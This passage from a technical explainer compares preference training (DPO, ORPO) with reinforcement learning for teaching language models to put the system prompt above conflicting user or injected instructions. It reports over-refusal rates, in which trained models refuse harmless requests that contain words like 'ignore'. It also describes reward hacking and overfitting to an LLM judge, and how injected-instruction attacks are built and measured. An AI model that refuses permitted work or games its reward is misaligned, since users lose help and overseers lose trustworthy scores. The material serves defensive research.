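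The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. The model should still follow users' other instructions, because a model that never did would be hard to subvert but useless. Suppose the system prompt sets up a car salesman bot. If a user asks it to speak Spanish, it should, because the request fits the job. If a user tells it to become a gardening helper or asks it to explain the Navier-Stokes equation, it should ignore the instruction and carry on with its task if it can, and refuse only if it can't.

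Companies now rank more than three sources of instructions, and an instruction's source doesn't always determine its priority. OpenAI gives each of its policies an authority level. Developers and users can't override its hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. But a user's request to be roasted generally takes priority over the default policy against abuse.

In early 2025, models often failed to keep to the system prompt when the user contradicted it. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models on simple constraints, which they followed 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing conflicted. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, GPT-4o followed the system prompt's constraint 40.8% of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so 16.4% of the time. Newer models keep to the system prompt far more often, judging by the IH-Benchmark results in the previous section.

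### Building a conflict

*SecAlign* makes conflict pairs from a public dataset by taking an example that has an instruction and a text to work on, then adding the instruction from an unrelated example to the end of the text. The chosen reply follows the original instruction, and the rejected reply follows the added one. Both replies are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, *SecAlign* put the original instruction in the system prompt and the text in the user message, so the two conflicted in every example.

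The trained models resisted injected instructions even when the training data didn't include that kind of attack, and their general chat quality hardly changed. The defence requires an application to keep its instructions separate from the text they apply to, and *SecAlign* doesn't guarantee resistance to future attacks.

These pairs teach a model to ignore every instruction in the user's text. That suits a translation service, where the text is only material to translate, but a chat assistant has to follow most of what its users ask.

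*SecAlign* also compared ORPO and DPO on the same pairs, using Llama 7B. Attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model succeeded 34% of the time after ORPO and 15% after DPO, while chat quality was about the same. ORPO took three quarters as much computing time as DPO. The comparison probably understates what ORPO can do, because ORPO ran after a separate SFT stage and with a setting of 0.1, presumably $\lambda$, which is low enough to make the training mostly further SFT.

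Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed that existing training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia contain conflicts over how to do a task but none between two entirely different tasks. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, they built pairs with that second kind of conflict, using text-processing commands that operate on each other. For example, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The chosen reply is the user's message inside tags, and the rejected reply is the system prompt with its case swapped. Short Python programs produce both replies, so the labels don't depend on a judge.

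Chen and colleagues include every combination of two commands in both orders. Swapping the commands swaps the labels but leaves the replies almost the same. This produces nearly reversed pairs, so a model can't rank them all correctly just by preferring XML tags.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it with DPO on 9,544 of these pairs. To measure resistance, they divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. Across four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, this ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Training on the new pairs together with 6,306 conventional conflict pairs gave a higher ratio than training on the conventional pairs alone, by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. Some of that second gain may come from having more data, since adding the new pairs more than doubled the training set.

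### Why conflicts alone lead to over-refusal

In many conflict pairs, the chosen reply is a refusal and the user's message contains a word such as "ignore" or "forget". A model can rank these pairs correctly by refusing whenever it sees such a word, without comparing the message with the system prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar effect in safety training, where harmless wording that accompanied harmful requests came to trigger refusals by itself. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) also names over-refusal as a shortcut that models can learn when they are trained on the hierarchy with reinforcement learning.

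The remedy is to add calibration pairs, in which a harmless request contains the same suspicious wording. The helpful answer is the chosen reply and a refusal is the rejected one. A user of the cold-email assistant might write "Forget the long introduction and just write the email". This request fits the system prompt, so the chosen reply is the email.

A short calculation shows how many calibration pairs are needed. Take only the pairs with suspicious wording, and let $p$ be the share of them that are conflicts where the model should refuse. Write $M$ for the margin by which the model favours refusing over complying. A model that reacts only to the wording has the same $M$ for conflicts and harmless requests, so its average loss is

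$$-\,p\log\sigma(M)\;-\;(1-p)\log\sigma(-M)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(M)=p$. If every pair is a conflict, $p$ is 1 and the model can bring the loss close to zero by always refusing. If 80% are conflicts, the best margin is 1.39 in favour of refusing, and the loss can't fall below 0.50. If half are conflicts, the best margin is zero and the loss can't fall below 0.693, as with reversed pairs. To do better, the model has to check whether the request conflicts with the system prompt.

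Two reinforcement learning studies, *HIPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), use equal numbers of prompts in which the system and user instructions conflict and prompts in which they are compatible. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) uses both kinds to train with a pairwise loss.

Adding harmless requests to the training data doesn't always stop a model from refusing them. Wallace and colleagues used SFT and RLHF to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on both harmless requests and requests that conflict with the system prompt. On most tests, it followed harmless instructions almost as well as a model without the hierarchy training. But it did worse when users asked permitted questions about the system prompt or made allowed requests that looked like attempts to bypass its safety rules.

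Refusals in the training data may matter more than conflicts do. Chen and colleagues trained only on conflicts, yet average performance on tasks without a conflict rose by only 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by only 1.1 for Gemma. This may be because neither reply in their pairs is a refusal. They also found that in a small fraction of cases their models did better with a conflict than without one, and they conclude that conflict-free examples are still necessary.

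### Gravity-Weighted DPO

The most detailed experiment with a hierarchy and DPO is Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They rank five levels of text:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | The platform's own rules |
| 1 | The developer's system prompt |
| 2 | Settings for the individual user, such as language |
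| 3 | The user's message |
| 4 | Data and tool outputs |

Any two levels can conflict, and the training set's roughly 8,700 preference pairs cover all ten combinations. They include 2,000 calibration pairs, for which GPT-4o mini rewrote ordinary requests to sound suspicious. For example, "What is Python?" became "Forget about the history and just explain what Python is." In these pairs, the chosen reply is the original answer and the rejected reply is a stock refusal.

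Ordinary DPO treats all conflicts alike. Bolliger and Jäger argue that it is worse for a web page to override the platform's rules than for it to override a user's request, and they add an offset $\delta$ to the loss to reflect this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GW}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta-\delta(i,j)\big)$$

Here $i$ is the level that the chosen reply follows and $j$ the level that the rejected reply follows. The term $\beta\,\Delta$ is the bracket from the ordinary DPO loss, so $\Delta$ is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two replies. Bolliger and Jäger tried two formulas for the offset, with $k=5$ levels:

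$$\delta_{\text{bilateral}}=\alpha\,(j-i)(k-1-i),\qquad \delta_{\text{linear}}=\alpha\,(j-i)$$

Both offsets grow with the distance between the levels, and the bilateral one also grows with the rank of the level being contradicted. With $\alpha=0.3$, a conflict between the system prompt (level 1) and the user's message (level 3) has a bilateral offset of $0.3\times2\times3=1.8$, while a conflict between the user's message and a tool's output has one of $0.3\times1\times1=0.3$. The linear offsets for the same two conflicts are 0.6 and 0.3. Calibration pairs have no offset.

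An offset keeps a pair influential for longer. With $\beta=0.1$ and an offset of 1.8, a pair has at least as much influence as a new DPO pair until the gap has widened by 18 units of log-probability. With an offset of 0.3, the limit is 3 units. Bolliger and Jäger describe these figures as gaps the trained model must reach, but the loss doesn't enforce a minimum.

They also added new tokens to the model to mark where each level begins and ends, and they added a learned vector that identifies the level to every token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT on about 10,000 examples and then with DPO, starting with conflicts between distant levels.

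The test had 458 conflicts and 994 harmless prompts, and GPT-4o judged the replies. Adherence is the share of conflicts in which the reply follows the higher level and not the lower one, averaged over the ten combinations. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| Training | Adherence, all levels | Adherence, system prompt against user | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
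| None | 0.245 | 0.162 | 4.4% |
| SFT | 0.332 | 0.250 | 9.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.814 | 0.926 | 12.0% |
| SFT, then DPO with bilateral offset | 0.838 | 0.926 | 5.7% |
| SFT, then DPO with linear offset | 0.719 | 0.735 | 2.4% |
| The same, without level embeddings | 0.677 | 0.926 | 57.6% |

The bilateral offset was no better than plain DPO at keeping the model to the system prompt when the user contradicted it. Its overall lead of 0.024 is about one standard error for a test of this size. The drop in over-refusal from 12.0% to 5.7% is too large to be sampling noise, but Bolliger and Jäger trained only one base model, with one random seed for each method, so the drop might not recur in another run.

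The linear result is a reason to be cautious. Its offsets are larger than plain DPO's, which are zero, and never larger than the bilateral ones, yet its adherence is well below both. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that the linear offset acts as a regulariser, lowering adherence somewhat but also reducing refusals of harmless prompts. But the linear model refused in 38.2% of the conflicts, against 18.1% for DPO and 10.9% for the bilateral version, so it often refused when it should have carried on with the higher-level task. If the offset has a smooth effect, adherence shouldn't fall and then rise as the offset grows. Variation between training runs could explain part of this pattern.

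The large gap between SFT and DPO isn't a fair test of training on pairs against training on good replies alone. Only about 1,000 of the SFT examples contained a conflict, and Bolliger and Jäger deliberately made those easy. The SFT model also gave empty replies to about half of the test prompts. Counting only non-empty replies raises its adherence to 0.562 and its over-refusal to about 18%.

Removing the level embeddings from the linear version raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 57.6%. Bolliger and Jäger think the model could still detect that a prompt had several parts but couldn't identify each part's level, so it refused by default. This model still scored 0.926 when the user contradicted the system prompt, the same as the best models in the table, so a developer who tested only conflicts would miss the over-refusal. The embeddings may matter less in other setups, since Chen and colleagues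 don't mention any and report little harm to ordinary performance.

### Did calibration work outside the test?

The calibration pairs seem to have taught a narrow lesson. XSTest, a public prompt set, includes 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe. The untrained model fully or partly refused 19% of these, the bilateral version 44%, and the plain DPO version 59%. The calibration pairs used words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass", whereas XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python process. The models may have learned that certain words are harmless, but not how to judge the request itself. A developer should therefore draw calibration requests from the product's real traffic, or at least vary what makes them look suspicious.

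Fewer refusals also meant less resistance to attacks. On TensorTrust, plain DPO withstood 90.6% of attacks and the bilateral version 81.8%. The model without level embeddings scored highest, at 96.9%, because it refused almost everything and this part of TensorTrust contains no legitimate requests.

High accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that a model will follow the right level when it writes its own replies. While choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Bolliger and Jäger tried six settings with the linear offset, and the model trained with each setting ranked at least 98.6% of held-out pairs correctly, averaged over the distances between levels. The final linear model followed the right level in only 71.9% of conflicts when it wrote its own replies. The pairs may have been easy to rank because, for several kinds of conflict, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the chosen replies and GPT-4o mini wrote the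 rejected ones, so the model could use the difference in style.

### Could ORPO use an offset?

Bolliger and Jäger tested the offset only with DPO. It would be simple to add to ORPO's penalty, though the argument here is reasoning and not an experimental result:

$$-\,\bar{\ell}_\theta(y_w\mid s,x)+\lambda\big(-\log\sigma(z-\delta(i,j))\big)$$

The same $\alpha$ would be far too large, because $z$, the log odds ratio, depends on averages per token. If the chosen reply has a $P$ of 0.5, the rejected reply's $P$ has to fall to 0.14 for $z$ to reach 1.8. Over 100 tokens, that is a gap of about 126 units of log-probability, compared with the 18 units of widening in DPO. The right $\alpha$ would also depend on the length of the replies.

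The offset would also do little at a small $\lambda$. In the worked example for ORPO, an offset of 1.8 raises the pair's weight in the penalty after training from 0.16 to 0.53. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty would still affect the chosen reply much less than the SFT term does. A larger $\lambda$ would strengthen the offset's effect but also increase the risk that the chosen reply becomes less likely.

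ORPO's SFT term could make over-refusal worse. When a user's message conflicts with the platform's rules, Bolliger and Jäger take the chosen reply from a pool of 15 stock refusals. The SFT term would keep making these refusals more likely even after the model had learned to prefer them. The term would help on calibration pairs, where it trains the model directly on useful answers. Conflict pairs for ORPO should therefore use refusals that name the task the assistant can help with, and the training data should include plenty of harmless requests with full answers.

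## How does training on pairs compare with RLHF?

RLHF can correct mistakes that no preference pair contains, because it scores replies the model has just written. Training on pairs takes less compute and is easier to run, and in theory DPO and RLHF lead to the same model. In practice, RLHF tends to do better than DPO when its reward is accurate and worse when it isn't. In the original ORPO paper, ORPO beat PPO, but the PPO models were weak. Recent work on system prompts often keeps the reinforcement learning and replaces human preferences with code checks or an LLM judge.

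### What a reward model adds

Suppose a developer trains the cold-email assistant on pairs until it stops writing to Tim Cook. It might now explain how to cancel the subscription, or agree to write the email if the user calls Apple a prospect. If the pairs contain neither kind of reply, the loss doesn't directly make them less likely. In RLHF, the model would write such replies during training, and the update would make them rarer, but only if the reward model gave them low scores. More frequent mistakes would also be corrected more often. A mistake that occurs in 5% of replies appears at least once in 19% of groups of four sampled replies.

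Developers can also keep pairs up to date with online DPO, in which they repeatedly sample replies from the current model, label them and train on the new pairs. They need new labels so often that the labels usually have to come from a reward model or an LLM judge, which makes online DPO less simple than standard DPO.

A developer can also reuse a reward model to score replies from later versions of the language model, filter training data, or pick the best of several replies, as was done for Janus. Its scores are easy to combine with others. If a system prompt asks for valid JSON and a friendly tone, code can check the JSON, the reward model can score the tone, and the developer can decide how much each counts, whereas a preference pair gives one label for both.

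The drawback of RLHF is the more complicated training run described earlier. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm than PPO, drops the network that estimates expected reward and instead compares each reply with others to the same prompt. Both algorithms remain open to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. A model trained on pairs can also learn shortcuts, but training on a fixed set of pairs rewards only the shortcuts found in those pairs.

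### Why the same objective produces different models

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, so the two methods should end with the same model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what this requires. The preference data must be unlimited, the reward model must be able to represent the true preferences, and the language model must be able to represent the best policy for them. With unlimited data, the outcome depends on the two models:

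| | Reward model can represent the true preferences | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best policy | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| Language model can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too simple, RLHF optimises the wrong target. DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a separate reward model. If the language model is too limited to represent the best policy, the two methods lead to different policies. Among the policies the model can represent, RLHF optimises for the highest average reward after the penalty for drift, while DPO optimises for the implied rewards that best predict the labels, so the DPO policy may write worse replies.

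*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that this compromise can leave a DPO-trained model with a lower true reward than it had before training, even with unlimited pairs and perfect optimisation. Whether this happens depends on how often each pair of replies appears in the data.

As an invented example, suppose the cold-email assistant has three possible replies to the Apple TV request: a flat refusal (true reward 0.5), a polite offer to help with sales emails (1), and the email to Tim Cook (−1). All three start out equally likely. Training can change only how cautious the model is, and more caution shifts probability away from the email and toward the refusal, with the polite offer in between. That would help, because the email is by far the worst reply.

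Now suppose that 90% of the pairs compare the refusal with the polite offer, 5% compare the refusal with the email, and 5% compare the polite offer with the email. The less cautious reply usually wins in the first group, so DPO makes the model less cautious. With $\beta = 0.1$ and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of the email rises from 33% to 88%, and the average reward falls from 0.17 to −0.76. RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same $\beta$ would raise the average to 0.53. DPO would raise it to 0.50 if all three comparisons were equally common.

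A real language model has billions of weights rather than one dial, so the effect should normally be much weaker. It could matter more when a developer trains only a small set of added weights, as with LoRA. Either way, a dataset made up mostly of close calls between acceptable replies is risky, so it should also include many pairs with the violations the developer most wants to prevent.

### Why DPO may need more pairs

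With limited data, DPO also has a harder learning problem than RLHF. A reward model scores a finished reply, but a language model has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so it must learn how well each possible opening is likely to turn out. That depends on both the reward and what the starting model tends to write next.

Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified task with two-token replies, a reward model can need far fewer pairs than DPO. Suppose the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the text. With $n$ pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, but DPO's only in proportion to $d/n$. They cite a measurement in which $k$ was between 4.2% and 7.5% of $d$. If $d$ is 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors, DPO would need about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many pairs for the same error. This estimate is rough because it ignores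 the constants in both formulas.

They also tested the theory on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the exact reward and half the language model's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak and all the language model's layers were trained. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, especially when there were few pairs.

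RLHF's success is still puzzling, because its reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling from the language model can't create any. The best-supported explanation they examined is that recognising a good reply is often easier than writing one. The reward model can then learn a fairly simple test from the pairs, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that do well on that test.

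Many system prompt rules fit this description. For example, checking that a long reply avoids 20 banned words is much easier than writing a good reply that avoids them. If Swamy and colleagues are right, RLHF should have its largest advantage on rules like this, and a smaller one on rules where judging is nearly as hard as writing, such as a rule that jokes must suit a persona.

Most of this theory doesn't apply to ORPO, because its loss isn't derived from the RLHF objective. Even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, there is no reason to expect ORPO and RLHF to produce the same policy.

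### DPO against PPO

Larger experiments mostly fit the same pattern. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF beat DPO on safety and programming tasks with Llama models when the reward was perfect, and Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that it could beat DPO on Tulu 2 models when the reward model was good. In one result from Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO, but the reward model was relatively weak because it started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes.

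Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can still fall short of RLHF when the language model is too limited to represent the right behaviour. They cite experiments by Swamy and colleagues on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, in which online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO. Sampling fresh replies from the model helps when the training data lacks its current mistakes, but it doesn't overcome the model's limits.

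All these studies concern general preferences, safety or programming, so they don't test whether a reward model can apply a different standard to each configuration.

### ORPO against PPO

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with PPO on the same OPT models and datasets they used to compare it with DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that ORPO won against PPO.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
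|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| OPT-350M | 79.4% | 85.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 65.9% | 65.7% |

PPO learned from a reward model with 350 million parameters, but the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model again judged the results. Where the two models disagreed, PPO was trained to prefer responses that the judge scored lower. Hong and colleagues attribute PPO's unusually low scores to this mismatch and to the instability of RLHF.

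At least one of the PPO runs probably made the model worse than the SFT model it started from. On UltraFeedback, the ORPO version of OPT-350M beat the PPO version 85.8% of the time but beat the SFT version only 80.5% of the time. PPO seems to have worked better on the largest model, where ORPO won 78.0% of comparisons with SFT on HH-RLHF but only 65.9% with PPO.

The result supports using ORPO in practice. A small team can easily train a bad model with PPO, and ORPO improved on SFT at every model size without a reward model. But the result doesn't show how ORPO would compare with a well-tuned RLHF run using a strong reward model.

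### HIPO: compliance as a constraint

*HIPO*, published in March 2026, compares reinforcement learning with DPO directly on system prompts. Its method, Hierarchical Instruction Policy Optimization, starts from a problem with using a single reward. If a developer adds a score for obeying the system prompt to a score for helping the user, a very helpful reply can make up for a violation. HIPO instead maximises usefulness on the condition that average compliance reaches a threshold $\tau$:

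$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{user}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm{sys}}]\ge\tau$$

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each reply twice on a scale from 0 to 1, once for compliance, ignoring what the user wanted, and once for usefulness, ignoring the system prompt. The email to Tim Cook would score low on compliance and high on usefulness.

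For each prompt, the model writes four replies. HIPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each reply two relative scores, $A_{\mathrm{user}}$ and $A_{\mathrm{sys}}$. It then combines them:

$$A = A_{\mathrm{user}}+\mu A_{\mathrm{sys}}$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. The multiplier $\mu$ sets how much compliance counts, and it changes after every step:

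$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu-\eta(\bar r_{\mathrm{sys}}-\tau)\big)$$

Here $\bar r_{\mathrm{sys}}$ is average compliance, smoothed over recent steps, and $\eta$ is the step size. In the experiments, $\tau$ was 0.7, $\eta$ was 0.07 and $\mu$ started at 2. If average compliance is 0.55, $\mu$ rises by about 0.01, and compliance counts slightly more in the next step. While the average stays above 0.7, $\mu$ falls towards zero and training shifts towards usefulness.

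### HIPO's results

*HIPO* sampled 2,000 combinations of system prompt and user message from SystemCheck, a dataset by Mu and colleagues. Half had a conflict, and 200 of the 2,000 were set aside for testing. The baselines were SFT on SystemCheck's example replies, DPO on its preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with only one of the two rewards. Each cell in the table gives compliance and then usefulness on the combinations with a conflict.

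| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Phi-3 3.8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.61 / 0.35 |
| SFT | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.66 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.38 |
| DPO | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.64 / 0.31 |
| Compliance reward only | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.24 | not run | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.21 |
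| Usefulness reward only | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.77 | not run | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.47 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

HIPO met or nearly met the compliance threshold on every model, and its replies were much more useful than those of the SFT and DPO models. It also led on prompts without a conflict, averaging 0.74 for compliance and 0.70 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.58 for SFT and 0.65 and 0.41 for DPO.

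In *HIPO*, DPO barely changed compliance. Its average gain on conflicts was 0.03, and most of the individual scores have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. Mu and colleagues got far larger gains from DPO with about 30,000 pairs, so HIPO's lead may be partly due to a weak DPO run. *HIPO* lists training settings for its own method but not for the DPO baseline.

*HIPO* also claims that the gains from SFT and DPO come almost entirely from prompts without a conflict. This is roughly true of SFT on the smallest Qwen model, but not of the five models together. Across all five, SFT raised average compliance by 0.02 on both kinds of prompt, and DPO raised it slightly more on prompts with a conflict.

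A model can average 0.70 for compliance while violating its system prompt in most conflicts, because under the judge's instructions, a typical major violation lowers the score by only 0.5. Suppose a model gives users exactly what they ask for in 60% of conflicts, scoring 0.5 for compliance and 1 for usefulness, and refuses in the rest, scoring 1 for compliance and 0 for usefulness. It would average 0.70 for compliance and 0.60 for usefulness, close to HIPO's results for Qwen3 4B. The averages don't show whether HIPO's models did this. Some conflicts also allow a reply that follows the system prompt and still helps the user, such as asking a student guiding questions when the system prompt forbids giving answers.

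Once the threshold $\tau$ is met, the method gives more weight to usefulness, so it rewards useful responses even when they break the system prompt. A developer who wants the system prompt to always take priority would need a much higher $\tau$, and should count violations instead of averaging scores.

### Does the lead survive a different judge?

DeepSeek-V3.2 both supplied the reward in training and graded the test, so a model could score well by learning this judge's preferences. To check for this, *HIPO* had three other models grade replies from the Qwen3 1.7B versions. The table shows the compliance scores these judges gave over the whole test set.

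| Training | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen-Plus | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.531 | 0.399 | 0.301 |
| SFT | 0.624 | 0.659 | 0.570 | 0.527 |
| DPO | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.384 | 0.293 |
| Compliance reward only | 0.745 | 0.572 | 0.549 | 0.504 |
| HIPO | 0.711 | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.489 |

HIPO's lead over DPO grows with the other judges. Its lead over SFT shrinks from 0.087 to 0.031 with GPT-4o and 0.010 with Qwen-Plus, and with Claude as the judge, HIPO trails SFT by 0.038.

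The model trained only for compliance is a clearer case of overfitting to the judge. It ranks first when the judge is DeepSeek, which supplied its reward, but below SFT with each of the other three judges. This contradicts *HIPO*'s description of the rankings as consistent across judges. The version trained with both rewards may have overfit less because its training stopped optimizing for DeepSeek's compliance score once that score was high enough.

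HIPO has a clearer advantage over SFT in avoiding over-refusal. When *HIPO* added a safety system prompt, the SFT version of Qwen3 1.7B refused 28% of harmless requests in one test, compared with 8.6% for HIPO and 7.6% for DPO. The SFT version was also more vulnerable to attacks, which succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% for HIPO and 27.7% for DPO.

This took far more computing than one pass through a file of pairs. Twenty passes over 1,800 prompts, with four replies to each, required 144,000 replies and 288,000 calls to the judge. The judge would still be affordable for a small model and short replies, but the cost grows with the length of the replies and system prompts.

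### Rewards from code instead of preferences

OpenAI avoided the problem of an unreliable judge by using tasks that code can grade. In March 2026, Guo and colleagues described training GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, a dataset of conflicts between instructions. Each task has a high-priority instruction, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and a Python program that checks whether the reply follows it. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a low reward nearly always means the model followed the wrong instruction.

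A second model writes the conflicting message, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it based on whether the reply passes the check. The messages therefore get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves, which can't happen with a fixed file of pairs. Guo and colleagues also mixed in a small number of other tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve general ability.

| Test | Before | After |
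|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 82% | 89% |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 88% | 95% |
| IFEval with constraints in the system prompt | 92% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, resisting attacks | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, allowed requests | 91% | 90% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains from training carried over to tests that code can't grade, including RealGuardrails. Paid human testers, who could keep refining their attacks, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before training and 11.7% after. But when Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate gradually rose, so the defence still had gaps.

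The fall in chat quality is a drawback. A Python check for the word "kiwi" gives the same reward to a thoughtful reply and a clumsy one, so most of this training did nothing to protect style. RLHF with a reward model for general quality, or preference pairs on ordinary requests, could help restore chat quality.

Like DPO, reinforcement learning needs harmless examples. Guo and colleagues included requests that look forbidden but aren't, and gave no reward for refusing them. Training without these tasks lowered the model's average score on over-refusal tests from 0.950 to 0.831 and its helpfulness on safety tests from 0.773 to 0.613, and raised its resistance to conflicting instructions only from 0.941 to 0.957. Guo and colleagues didn't train a model on pairs made from the same tasks, so their results don't show how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

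Most system prompts also contain rules that code can't check, such as keeping a warm tone. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) combined code checks with a large reasoning model that judged the remaining rules. Two models trained this way by reinforcement learning, on about 22,000 examples, improved on several tests of instruction following, including tests with constraints they hadn't seen in training, and kept their general abilities.

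Code checks are also open to gaming, since a reply can pass the check and still be a poor answer. One remedy is to add a bonus for quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus of this form:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{check}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\mathrm{check}}>0\ \text{and}\ s_{\mathrm{judge}}>\bar s\,\big]$$

The reply gets the extra $\alpha$ only if its reward from the check is positive and its judge score $s_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is above the judge's average $\bar s$, so good writing can't make up for failing the check entirely. This condition serves much the same purpose as HIPO's constraint but applies to each reply separately.

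The paper's own correction, CALIF, needs neither a judge nor written quality criteria. It beat the judge bonus on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B, whether the judge was the starting model or a larger one. The judge bonus usually led to higher scores for response quality, but the bonus and those scores came from the same judging prompt, so, as with HIPO, part of that advantage may reflect the judge rather than better responses.

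### Using a reward without reinforcement learning

A developer can also train a reward on system prompt pairs and use it while the model writes, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) trained a small network, called a reward head, on about 65,000 pairs from the Multifaceted Collection. The head takes the model's internal vectors as input and scores every candidate for the next token. It keeps the system prompt's vectors separate from the rest so it can use them at each step. Training uses the ordinary reward model loss, applied to each reply's average token score.

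During generation, SyRuP takes the model's ten most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\ell(v)+w_r\,r(v)+w_c\big[\ell(v)-\ell_{\mathrm{neutral}}(v)\big]$$

Here $\ell(v)$ is the model's score for token $v$, $r(v)$ is the reward head's score, and $\ell_{\mathrm{neutral}}(v)$ is the model's score when a neutral prompt replaces the system prompt. The last term is almost the same as the classifier-free guidance described earlier, and the chosen weight $w_c = 2$ corresponds to $\gamma = 3$.

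Kim and colleagues tested SyRuP on the 921 items that Lee and colleagues used for Janus, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared SyRuP with picking the best of four replies and with GenARM. GenARM trains an adapted copy of the model on the same pairs and steers generation with the kind of implied reward that DPO uses.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
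| Unchanged model | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Best of four replies | 3.60 | 3.92 | 4.04 |
| GenARM | 3.74 | 4.08 | 4.18 |
| SyRuP | 3.95 | 4.23 | 4.32 |

SyRuP's lead over GenARM came from combining its reward head with guidance. On the Qwen model, the reward head alone scored 3.43, well below GenARM, and guidance alone scored 3.68. The lead therefore doesn't show that an explicit reward learns more from pairs than DPO's implicit one.

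Much of the improvement also isn't specific to the system prompt. Each user message in this test comes with several system prompts, so Kim and colleagues could grade a reply by the criteria written for a different prompt. Under these mismatched criteria, SyRuP scored 3.58 and the unchanged Qwen model scored 3.12, a gain about two thirds as large as under the matching criteria.

The results on other tests were mixed. On IFEval, SyRuP and GenARM scored too close together to tell which was better. In a test where users contradicted the system prompt over several turns, SyRuP raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 6.5% to 25.0%, compared with 9.6% for GenARM. On RealGuardrails, SyRuP raised the pass rate only from 16.7% to 23.0%, so the small model still failed most cases even with guidance.

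Giving the reward head too much influence can also make the model much worse. On the items used for tuning, where the minimum score is 1, the Qwen model scored 3.91 with $w_r$ at 0.05, 2.24 at 0.5, and 1.46 at 1. Restricting the choice to ten plausible tokens didn't prevent the drop. RLHF carries a similar risk when the penalty for drift is too weak, but here a developer can fix the problem by lowering $w_r$, without retraining the model.

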